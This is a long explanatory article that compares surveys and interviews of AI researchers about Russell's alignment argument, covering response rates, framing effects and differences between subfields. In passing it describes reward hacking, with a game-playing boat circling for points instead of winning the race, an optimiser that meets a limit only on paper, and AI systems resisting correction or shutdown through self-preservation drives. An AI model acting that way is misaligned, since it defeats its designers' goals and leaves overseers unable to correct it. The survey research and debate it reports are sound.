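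The last row shows that a rough safeguard can be enough. When the law requires only half of what the owner wants spent on waste treatment, the loss is 2 units instead of everything. Designers don't have to weigh every concern correctly if they can set a crude lower limit on each one. But they do have to think of every concern, and the system must not be able to meet a limit only on paper, for example by recording the cost of a new car park as waste treatment.

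In all these cases the owner could look at the result and change the objective next year. A small error does much more harm if she can't. Duvenaud told Gates that his favourite analogy for the danger was that primates had built something "very slightly smarter than them, and very slightly unaligned", and that "now it does not matter what any monkey does." The monkeys' problem is mostly that they can't correct us. Our values could differ only slightly from theirs and we could still turn the jungle into farmland.

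This suggests a more exact version of the objection, that a system can be wrong about many things as long as it lets people correct it. Some alignment researchers already use "aligned" in roughly this way, to describe a system that is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it sometimes misunderstands. A misunderstanding usually does little harm if the system accepts correction, but a slight error that makes it resist correction could be disastrous.

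*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* offers a related defence, arguing that we don't need AI systems with long-term goals that "we're happy to see optimized extremely hard". It takes seriously the concern that strange motives could lead a very powerful system to catastrophe, but considers this less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, particularly for systems of intermediate ability, which could help researchers make later ones safe. In the factory example, the advice means using an optimiser that stops at 85, 8 and 7.

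The objection is therefore sound for systems that optimise moderately and accept correction. Critics doubt that developers will keep to such systems when a competitor can earn more with one that optimises harder, or that developers will be able to tell the two kinds apart. People who accept the objection think useful work rarely requires pushing an objective to its extreme.

### Misuse and other large-scale risks

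The 17 people who were more worried about misuse were not disputing any step of the argument. The neuroscientist raised misuse at the start of the interview, before hearing about alignment, and mentioned government surveillance and military targeting. The best case for putting misuse first is that it is already happening, so nobody has to speculate about future systems to see it.

Researchers can worry about both misuse and misalignment, but work on one doesn't always help with the other. If alignment means obedience to whoever operates an AI system, progress on it makes the system more useful to a dictator who wants to find dissidents. Researchers who worry mainly about misuse can therefore have a principled reason to hesitate over alignment work. But if the alignment argument is correct, the dictator may lose control of the system too, and the danger to everyone else would then come from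 the system rather than from him.

Eleven interviewees thought other risks were worse than AI, and some of them were concerned about nuclear war. Gates believed that the invasion of Ukraine had influenced this group. When asked about the collapse of society, the neuroscientist considered "climate change, pandemic or nuclear war" much more likely causes than AI. The neuroscientist also accepted the alignment argument, so a person can hold both views.

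Gates replied that far fewer people work on making advanced AI safe than on making it more capable. One more researcher may therefore make more difference in AI safety than in a crowded field, though this doesn't show that AI is the greater risk. Gates also thought that a hostile AI system could use synthetic biology to cause a pandemic, so the risks overlap. How they compare in size depends on when highly intelligent systems will arrive and how likely they are to go wrong, and the interviewees disagreed widely about both.

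### What they said would persuade them

Some interviewees wanted to see the problem in existing systems before they would consider working on it. Gates could offer an example of reward hacking, in which a system was trained to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* with points as its reward. The boat circled in one corner of the course collecting bonus points instead of winning the race. Gates had no comparable example for instrumental incentives, and told the Stanford audience that "nothing like this happens in current day AI systems". It was reasonable in 2022 to reject that argument for lack of evidence. Experiments and incidents since then, including several in 2026, have provided more evidence to consider.

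Seven interviewees said it was too early to work out how to make advanced AI safe, because they would first need to know what type was coming. Gates partly sympathised, because someone who worried about alignment in the 1950s, long before deep learning, could hardly have made much progress. The strength of this objection depends on how far away advanced AI is.

Interviewees who found the alignment argument valid were about as likely to be interested in working on alignment as those who did not. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 32% of those who found the argument valid were interested or already working on it, compared with 31% of the others. Gates had often skipped the question about working on alignment with people who rejected the arguments, so the sceptics in this comparison were probably more sympathetic than sceptics overall. Of the 55 people who answered that question,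 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of them wanted to learn more first, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive.

The neuroscientist readily accepted the argument but told Gates that the problem was "something to get to eventually." To treat it as more urgent, the neuroscientist would have needed strong evidence that generally intelligent systems were close or that computational neuroscience was contributing to the danger. The neuroscientist also said that people who understand these algorithms have "in some sense a duty" to stand up to such problems if they arise.

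## The AI Impacts surveys: is this an important problem?

In October 2023, 54% of the researchers who rated Russell's argument in the AI Impacts survey called the problem very important or put it among the most important in the field. They read the argument on a screen and chose one of five answers, so no interviewer could persuade them and nobody had to interpret their answers. However, about 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part, and those who did could not say which part of the argument they accepted.

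Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four rounds of the survey. The first two, in 2016 and 2022, went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added four publication venues, which could have made the results harder to compare with earlier years. But according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had very similar opinions to the full sample.

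### The three questions and the answers

AI Impacts puts most of its questions to a random subset of respondents, which keeps the survey to about 15 minutes. The people who rated Russell's argument should therefore resemble the other respondents, but there were far fewer of them than the headline totals. For comparison, 167 people in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023 answered a related question about the priority of AI safety research.

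After reading the passage from Russell, respondents rated the problem's importance, its difficulty and the value of working on it today. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* calls the subject of these questions "the alignment problem". The journal version calls it Russell's description of "a key concern", which is more accurate because the passage also contains the claim about self-preservation.

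The table lists the answers from lowest to highest. For importance, they run from "not a real problem" to "among the most important problems in the field". For difficulty and value, the middle answer means "the same as other problems". The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Question | Round | Lowest three answers | Highest two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an important problem? | 2016 | 11%, 19%, 31% | 34%, 5% |
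| Is it an important problem? | 2022 | 42% together | 58% together |
| Is it an important problem? | 2023 | 46% together | 41%, 13% |
| How hard is it? | 2016 | 7%, 19%, 42% | 23%, 10% |
| How hard is it? | 2023 | 43% together | 36%, 21% |
| How valuable is work on it today? | 2016 | 22%, 41%, 28% | 7%, 1% |

The share who thought work on the problem less valuable than work on other problems fell from 63% in 2016 to 40% in 2022.

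Opinion on the problem's importance changed a lot between 2016 and the summer of 2022, and hardly at all in the following year. ChatGPT can't explain the rise, because it came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The fall from 58% in 2022 to 54% in 2023 could easily be due to chance, if about as many people rated Russell's argument as answered the question about safety research. The earlier rise of 19 points is too large to be due to chance.

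### Important and hard, but not more valuable to work on

In 2023 most respondents thought the problem very important and harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. The answer options explain part of this difference. A researcher can rate ten different problems "very important", while the questions about value and difficulty require a comparison with the rest of the field. The only importance answer that makes such a comparison is the top one, that the problem is among the most important in the field, and only 13% chose it. In 2016, 5% chose that answer and 8% thought work on the problem more valuable than other work, so the two questions gave similar results when both involved a comparison.

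Respondents who did not think work on this problem was more valuable than work on other problems may still have thought it equally valuable. In 2022, 60% rated it at least as valuable.

The problem's difficulty may also be a reason not to work on it. Suppose a researcher thinks Russell's problem is three times as important as her current one, but that a year spent on it is only a quarter as likely to produce anything useful. By her own estimates, she should keep working on her current problem.

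Another possible reason is that the systems Russell describes seemed far away. Respondents in 2022 gave an even chance that by 2060 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. In 2023 respondents put that date at 2047. If distance had been the main reason for putting off the work, respondents should have valued it noticeably more in 2023, but they still did not generally think it more valuable than other work. This is a weak test, because 2047 was still 24 years away and the two rounds had different respondents. The anonymised data are public, so somebody could check whether respondents who expected such machines sooner also thought the work more valuable.

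Respondents were much keener on AI safety research in general, and 70% of them in 2023 wanted society to give it higher priority. AI Impacts defined it as any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, such as interpretability, formal verification and policy research. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of machine-learning researchers, found 68% in favour of higher priority. Its definition was also broad, and covered making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Neither figure is a good measure of agreement with Russell's alignment argument, because respondents could want more of all this research without having a strong opinion about his argument.

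### What respondents expected AI systems to do

The 2023 round came closer to testing the argument itself. About 650 respondents estimated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. According to the preprint, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% that they would often surprise people. The median respondent gave only one trait, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance.

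Finding unexpected ways to achieve goals could describe either reward hacking or a program such as AlphaGo, whose unforeseen moves were what its designers wanted. Respondents also only had to expect this of "at least some" systems. Still, they were clearly more likely to expect surprising solutions than power-seeking, whereas Gates's interviewees accepted the alignment and instrumental-incentives arguments about equally often. Some of the 54% may therefore have been thinking only of the part of Russell's passage about objectives.

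### The 2024 round

AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. They then removed almost a quarter of the replies, which came from people they had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

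Neither Portfolio's account nor AI Impacts' online summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, includes a result for Russell's argument. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those in earlier rounds. If the organisers kept reusing questions, they probably asked about Russell's argument again.

| Round | Researchers in the results | Russell's problem "very important" or higher | Want more priority for safety research | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
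|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 39% | 49% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 58% | 68% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 54% | 70% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | No result in the summary | 72% | 2042 |

The closest thing to a result on misspecification comes from a list of scenarios for the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 46% of respondents thought a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 43% said the same of an AI that causes a catastrophe, compared with 83% for the spread of false information, such as deepfakes. In the 2023 questionnaire, the scenarios behind the 46% and 43% figures both involved AI systems with the wrong goals, one ending in catastrophe and the other in people having less of a role in decisions.

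The drop from the 54% who called Russell's problem very important to the later 46% does not show that opinion has cooled, because the two questions differed. A researcher could think badly set goals are a deep problem but expect no dangerous system before 2060, and so give a high answer about the problem and a low one about the next thirty years.

The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small change of opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across all three wordings of the question, the share of people who put the chance at 10% or more rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% (of 1,489 people) in 2024.

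### Who answered and who didn't

Critics have mostly objected to the response rate. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had been less likely to open the survey. This would be *non-response bias*, which occurs when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't.

Grace replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. She argues that a 15% response rate is normal or even high. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, roughly the size of the 2023 mailing. A recent survey of AI researchers by another group had a response rate of 4%.

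A survey with a normal response rate can still give a biased result if the 85% who didn't reply differ from those who did. Even a small difference could remove the majority in favour of Russell's argument. In 2023, 54% of respondents rated the problem very important or higher. If 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, the share among everyone AI Impacts contacted would be just under half. For the overall share to fall to a quarter, however, the share among non-respondents would have to be only 20%. So the survey can't establish that most researchers think the problem very important, but it is good evidence that many do.

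Grace has several reasons to think the difference is not so large. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts also offered everyone $50, which attracts people with no interest in AI risk, after a small trial showed that payment substantially raised the response rate. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Among people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so very few can have left because of the questions about catastrophe.

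That last point applies to 2023 but not to 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished the survey. The 2022 figure of 58% rating Russell's problem very important or higher is therefore more open to doubt than the 2023 figure of 54%.

The organisers have also compared respondents with people who didn't reply. In 2016 the non-respondents had been in the field longer (an average of 11.1 years, against 8.6) and had more citations. Seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes in 2023, which suggests that the missing senior researchers did not distort those answers much. Women and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to take part, but Grace thinks the resulting errors are small and partly cancel out. These comparisons can't detect the bias lilly had in mind, since two researchers of the same age, sex and background may disagree completely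 about AI risk.

### The organisers' own concerns

AI Impacts has known links to people who worry about AI risk, and some recipients recognise its name or Grace's. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to respond, and says a handful of people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. She also knows of a few researchers who refused to take part because of their opinions.

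Her main defence against the first worry is that such enthusiasts are rare. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them rated Russell's problem very important or higher, leaving them out would only reduce the 54% to 49%. That correction is harsh, because it is not obvious that a survey should exclude people who have studied its subject. Varying the logos and affiliations on the invitations also made little difference to the response rate.

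Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, paid for the survey. Grace finds it implausible that this biased the results. Funding for such work was easy to find, and AI Impacts spent much of the money on paying respondents in order to reduce non-response bias.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the organisers wanted a biased sample, but funders and organisers can also influence which questions appear. Respondents read Russell's argument, including his examples of the genie and King Midas, but no reply to it. They could answer that it was not a real problem, and 11% did in 2016. A fairer test would also show half the respondents a good objection, such as the argument that perfect alignment is not needed, and compare the two groups.

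### How much the wording matters

In 2023 respondents gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but put the date for an even chance that machines could do every occupation at 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together. The results also showed *framing effects*, in which a seemingly unimportant choice of wording changes the answer. People given probabilities and asked for years put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while people given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz headed his discussion "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

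One inconsistency bears directly on the alignment argument. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similar disaster. It asked others for the probability that a human inability to control advanced AI would cause it. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Yet the 2023 respondents gave it a higher probability:

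| What causes the disaster | People answering | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

If the wording made no difference, a gap this large between the means would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 answers differed in the same direction. Describing how a disaster might happen apparently makes it seem more likely. Russell's passage does this at greater length, so it may well have raised the importance ratings.

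Some of the apparent contradictions may not be real contradictions. Fewer people gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction as the example, than to extinction or severe disempowerment. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post, pointed out that these answers are consistent if some people think it would be good for humans to lose power. That can't explain the answers about control, because both of those questions describe the same outcome.

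AI Impacts checks for framing effects by asking some questions in several versions and reporting how the answers differ. For Russell's argument it has published results from only one wording, so nobody knows how much a drier passage would change them. The trend is more reliable than any single figure. If respondents read much the same passage in each round, its wording can't explain why the share who thought the problem at least very important rose from 39% to 58%.

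### Researchers who are not forecasters

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* concedes that its respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that experts often predict badly even in their own subjects. The forecasts have also been unstable. The predicted date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Either the earlier respondents missed something important or the later ones overreacted to a remarkable year.

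This criticism weakens the extinction estimates more than the answers about Russell's argument. Machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of how civilisations end, but they know how often systems do things their designers didn't want, and how hard that is to fix. Their rating of the problem's importance still depends partly on a forecast, because a fault that matters only in very powerful systems is less important if nobody is going to build them.

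Grace replies that governments have to guess about the future, and that informed guesses are better than unacknowledged ones. She also thinks the answers are useful even if they are poor forecasts, because they disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about it. The survey is convincing on that point even if everyone who didn't reply rejected Russell's argument, because the 54% in 2023 would still be about 8% of everyone AI Impacts managed to contact.

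Her best evidence that worried people did not inflate the results comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little" had at most talked about it a few times, and were unlikely to have taken the survey to promote a cause. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

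The answers match less closely than the medians suggest. A median that tends to fall on round numbers can hide real differences, and people who had thought more about AI risk did give higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. The comparison also doesn't show how many sceptics ignored the invitation. And it makes the complaint about expertise harder to dismiss, because the respondents least likely to have an agenda had put the least thought into their 5%. AI Impacts has published the comparison for extinction but not for Russell's argument, where it would be more informative because people can judge whether an argument points at an important problem soon after first reading it, but few can estimate the probability of human extinction that quickly.

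## Surveys that asked researchers what worries them, without stating the argument

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, which the team defined as catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. The same researchers could still have produced AI Impacts' result, in which 54% of respondents called Russell's problem at least very important. AI Impacts showed people an argument and asked them to rate it, while the UCL team asked for a single worry without suggesting any.

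### The UCL survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository since 2020. They emailed a random sample of 99,516 and analysed 4,260 responses. About three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 71% had a PhD. The list included scientists who use AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI, so it covered a wider range of people than the surveys by AI Impacts, which question conference authors.

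Of the respondents, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or that the two were balanced, and 9% thought the risks were greater. But more disagreed (40%) than agreed (29%) that AI should be developed as quickly as possible (Tech Brew, 2025).

The open question about worries received 3,718 answers. The team sorted them by hand after topic-modelling software proved unhelpful. One researcher first read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories, which the team later reduced to 51. The percentages add up to about 137% because the team could put an answer in up to three categories.

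| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, including incorrect use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

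The alignment and control category was slightly larger than existential risk and tied for ninth place with privacy, performance and regulation. Karanam, the survey's main coder, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story", partly because more people worried about alignment or control. Between 4% and 7.4% of the answers fell into at least one of these two categories, depending on how many fell into both. Adding the last three categories in the table would raise the total to at most 12%.

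O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, combining those categories into one figure, but they report existential risk separately. It is therefore fairer to compare the 25% with the total of under 12% than with the 3% for existential risk alone. Even so, respondents were clearly more worried about what people would do with AI than about what AI would do by itself.

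Some answers in other categories also concern misspecification. The team filed a complaint that AI "can very confidently convey wrong information" under performance, but a system that does this is failing to do what its designers wanted. Its writer might readily agree with the first half of the alignment argument without having any opinion about highly intelligent systems.

People who named misuse did not necessarily reject the argument either. One wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", but Gates's neuroscientist, who accepted the argument, had also raised misuse first.

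O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. This fits poorly with their finding that 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and 24% disagreed, although the team did not define AGI or ask when it would arrive. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5%, against 1% of those who disagreed). Similarly, Gates's interviewees were more likely to accept the alignment argument if they expected advanced AI. But 5% is still very low, so doubts about AGI can't be the main reason so few respondents named these risks.

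The subtitle of Karanam's article, "Our survey suggests not", is stronger than the data justify. Someone who worries most about misinformation may also be very concerned about extinction, but the open question let respondents name only one worry.

### How 3% and 54% can both be right

Suppose 100 researchers answer both questions, and each has one greatest worry:

| Number of researchers | Rating of Russell's problem | Greatest worry |
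|---|---|---|
| 3 | Among the most important in the field | Human extinction |
| 4 | Among the most important in the field | AI that people can't control |
| 6 | Among the most important in the field | Malicious use |
| 41 | Very important | Misinformation, jobs or another everyday harm |
| 46 | Less than very important | Hype, bias or another everyday harm |

AI Impacts would report that 54% of this group rated the problem very important or higher, and that 13% gave it the top rating. The UCL team would report 3% for existential risk and 4% for alignment and control. All four figures match the published results to the nearest whole number, and nobody has contradicted themselves. One of the 41 might name misinformation as her greatest worry because she thinks it is damaging elections today, and still call Russell's problem very important because she thinks a misaligned system could do far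 more damage in twenty years.

If the 46 researchers in the last row all decided that Russell's problem was very important, agreement would rise from 54% to 100%, but the UCL figures would stay the same as long as their greatest worries did. The UCL figures would also stay the same if the 47 people in the two rows above decided that it was not a real problem. So the open-ended question is very weak evidence of how many researchers accept the alignment argument, and much better evidence of how often it is at the front of their minds.

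People can also name only the worries that occur to them. Fewer than half of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment, and a researcher who has never come across the argument might find it convincing on first reading it. On the other hand, Russell's vivid passage could have inflated the ratings.

AI Impacts' respondents combined these opinions, as the invented researchers in the table do. According to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, in the same 2023 survey that produced the 54%, 86% thought misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, 79% thought so about manipulation of public opinion, 73% about authoritarian misuse and 71% about economic inequality. If AI Impacts had asked these people for their greatest worry, many would probably have named one of these risks.

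A study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also shows that people who think many risks are serious will spread their votes widely if they can choose only a few. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes the 272 participants as specialists in AI risk assessment, so their answers are weak evidence of what machine-learning researchers in general think. The participants judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if nobody took further precautions. When they picked their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

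### AI Impacts' criticism and the UCL team's response

Katja Grace criticised the UCL survey in AI Impacts' FAQ, which came out before the 2026 paper. She complained that the results included only 4% of those invited, that the team reported no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, that outsiders couldn't check how it had chosen the survey population, and that it had apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys.

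Her comparison of response rates exaggerates the difference. AI Impacts' 15% includes everyone who answered any question, while her 4% for UCL includes only the people in the final analysis. The UCL team's own figure of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. Among people who finished, the rates were about 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for UCL. AI Impacts still had a much higher response rate, perhaps partly because it paid respondents and UCL did not.

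Grace is right about the exclusions. Respondents completed 5,318 surveys, and the paper doesn't explain in detail why 1,058 of them were left out of the analysis. The only further condition it mentions is that respondents had to consent at the start. Her complaint about the survey population is weaker against the 2026 paper, which explains that the team took names from four subject categories of the repository and emailed a random selection.

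O'Donovan and colleagues cite Grace's criticism in a footnote as "an interesting response" but don't answer it point by point. They say their response rate is similar to the 8% in Bao and colleagues' survey of AI scientists, and accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply. Response bias would have to be very large to change the main result. For the true share naming existential risk to be 10%, people with that worry would need to have been only about a third as likely to take part as everyone else.

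They also criticise AI Impacts, arguing that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain they are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers have also objected to the framing of AI Impacts' questions. The complaint about leaving no room for other ways of thinking also applies to the question about Russell's argument, because respondents could rate the problem only as he had described it.

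The two sides nearly agree that AI researchers often express more concern about issues other than human extinction. Grace reports this anecdotally and says that some of her respondents wrote in such risks themselves.

### The AAAI panel and the Cybernews poll

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research that its president, Francesca Rossi, led. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67% of respondents were academics and 53% were in North America. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 77% prioritised systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing AGI.

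Neither answer shows whether respondents accept the alignment argument. The first is about whether current methods will lead to highly intelligent systems, while the argument is about what such systems would do. The second is unsurprising, because few people would say they preferred an unacceptable balance of risks. Someone could also choose the safer option out of concern about bias, job losses or misalignment.

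The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the summer's incidents involving frontier AI systems. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports what they considered the greatest danger from AI over the next ten years:

| Greatest danger | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Misuse by people | 37.9% |
| Structural effects, such as concentration of power | 28.2% |
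| Misaligned AI systems | 20.4% |

Playtech describes misaligned systems as pursuing objectives other than those their designers intended, which is close to Gates's wording. But the 20.4% is only 21 people. Even if the respondents had been a random sample of all AI researchers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 29%. Playtech gives no response rate and warns that the poll does not represent a consensus. The respondents' fields included AI alignment, and a few extra alignment researchers could noticeably raise the figure in such a small sample.

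The answers also depended on the question. When Cybernews asked about AI that improves itself, 65 people thought it very or somewhat plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. At least 44 of them had not chosen misalignment as the greatest danger. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, although nearly half expected AI's overall effect on humanity to be good.

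Cybernews offered a few broad options, one of which was misalignment, while UCL respondents gave their own answers, which the team then sorted into 51 categories. This difference alone could account for the fivefold increase from UCL's 4.0% for alignment and control to Cybernews's 20.4% two years later, so the figures don't establish that concern grew. To find out whether the events of 2026 changed what researchers worry about most, somebody would have to ask a similar sample UCL's open question again and sort the answers in the same way.

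## How answers differ between research communities

Researchers in some subfields accept the alignment argument more readily than those in others. Among Gates's interviewees, 7 of the 12 who published on language processing never called it valid, compared with 3 of the 17 who published on safety, fairness, robustness and related subjects. However, the groups are small, and some differences disappear when interviewees are grouped by how they describe their own fields.

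### Subfields in the 2022 interviews

Gates's team sorted interviewees into subfields by the interests listed on their websites and Google Scholar pages. One person could belong to several groups. The table shows the share of each group that never called an argument valid. The group sizes are estimates chosen to best fit the percentages for the alignment argument, and a few may be off by one or two people.

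| Subfield | People | Alignment argument | Instrumental-incentives argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing systems | 6 | 67% | 33% |
| Language processing | 12 | 58% | 45% |
| Computer vision | 21 | 57% | 47% |
| Mathematics or theory | 16 | 56% | 44% |
| Computational neuroscience or biology | 10 | 50% | 44% |
| Applications or data analysis | 19 | 42% | 42% |
| Robotics | 8 | 38% | 50% |
| Optimisation | 13 | 38% | 46% |
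| Deep learning | 26 | 35% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 20 | 30% | 42% |
| Near-term safety and related | 17 | 18% | 29% |
| Inference | 8 | 12% | 22% |
| All who answered | 95 | 42% | 40% |

Researchers in language processing and reinforcement learning differ by 28 percentage points on the alignment argument. Both groups are small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 points in the opposite direction to 55 points, and chance could easily explain the difference. The safety group differs more clearly from everybody else (18% against 47%), with an interval from 4 to 46 points. But even if no subfield really differed from the rest, comparing twelve of them would give about a one in four chance of finding a difference this unlikely. The safety group also includes the few interviewees who worked on alignment itself, who would be expected to agree with the argument.

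The results also depend on how researchers are classified. When the team used interviewees' own descriptions of their work, the share of deep-learning researchers who never called the alignment argument valid rose from 35% to 55%, while the share of theorists fell from 56% to 44%. Most machine-learning researchers could list deep learning among their interests, so the label does not identify a very distinct community. Only about 11 people named deep learning as their field in the interview.

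Results for four groups barely changed. By their own descriptions, 62% of vision researchers, 57% of language researchers, 31% of reinforcement-learning researchers and 17% of near-term safety researchers never called the argument valid. The differences between these groups are the most worth explaining.

### Familiarity, seniority and sector

Before the interview, 76% of interviewees had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. The published correlation implies that 46 of the 73 people who had heard of AI safety (63%) accepted the alignment argument, compared with 9 of the 22 who had not (41%). The gap was smaller for alignment, where about 63% of those who had heard of it accepted the argument, compared with 54% of those who had not. Neither gap is large enough to rule out chance. More than half of the people who accepted the argument (30 of 55) had never heard of alignment.

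People who accepted both the alignment and instrumental-incentives arguments had a noticeably higher average h-index than the others, but a comparison by rank, which a few heavily cited people cannot dominate, showed no clear relationship. Academics at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). But the team tested several hundred correlations and warned against calling any of them significant. Academics accepted both arguments slightly more often than people in industry, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

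### Field's survey of what researchers know

Field looked more closely at whether sceptics reject the case for AI risk because they are unfamiliar with it. Of his 111 respondents, 66% were academics and 16% worked in industry. Few were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship on which Field did the study.

Respondents rated their knowledge of four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. A third had either never heard of the alignment problem or only heard of it. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea behind the instrumental-incentives argument. Field's abstract misleadingly gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

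Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that owners can always turn them off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect systems to have drives for self-preservation and to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

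Field calls these two distinct worldviews, but many respondents mixed them. He linked two opinions if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, even though they belong to opposite clusters.

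Average answers by profession show more precisely where people disagreed. On this scale, 1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree".

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
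| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than other participants to expect self-preservation drives. The two groups differed far more on whether people could switch such a system off. The comparison is rough because only ten safety researchers took part, but the pattern resembles the objections in Gates's interviews that disputed only the danger.

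### Does unfamiliarity explain the disagreement?

Among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting its premises.

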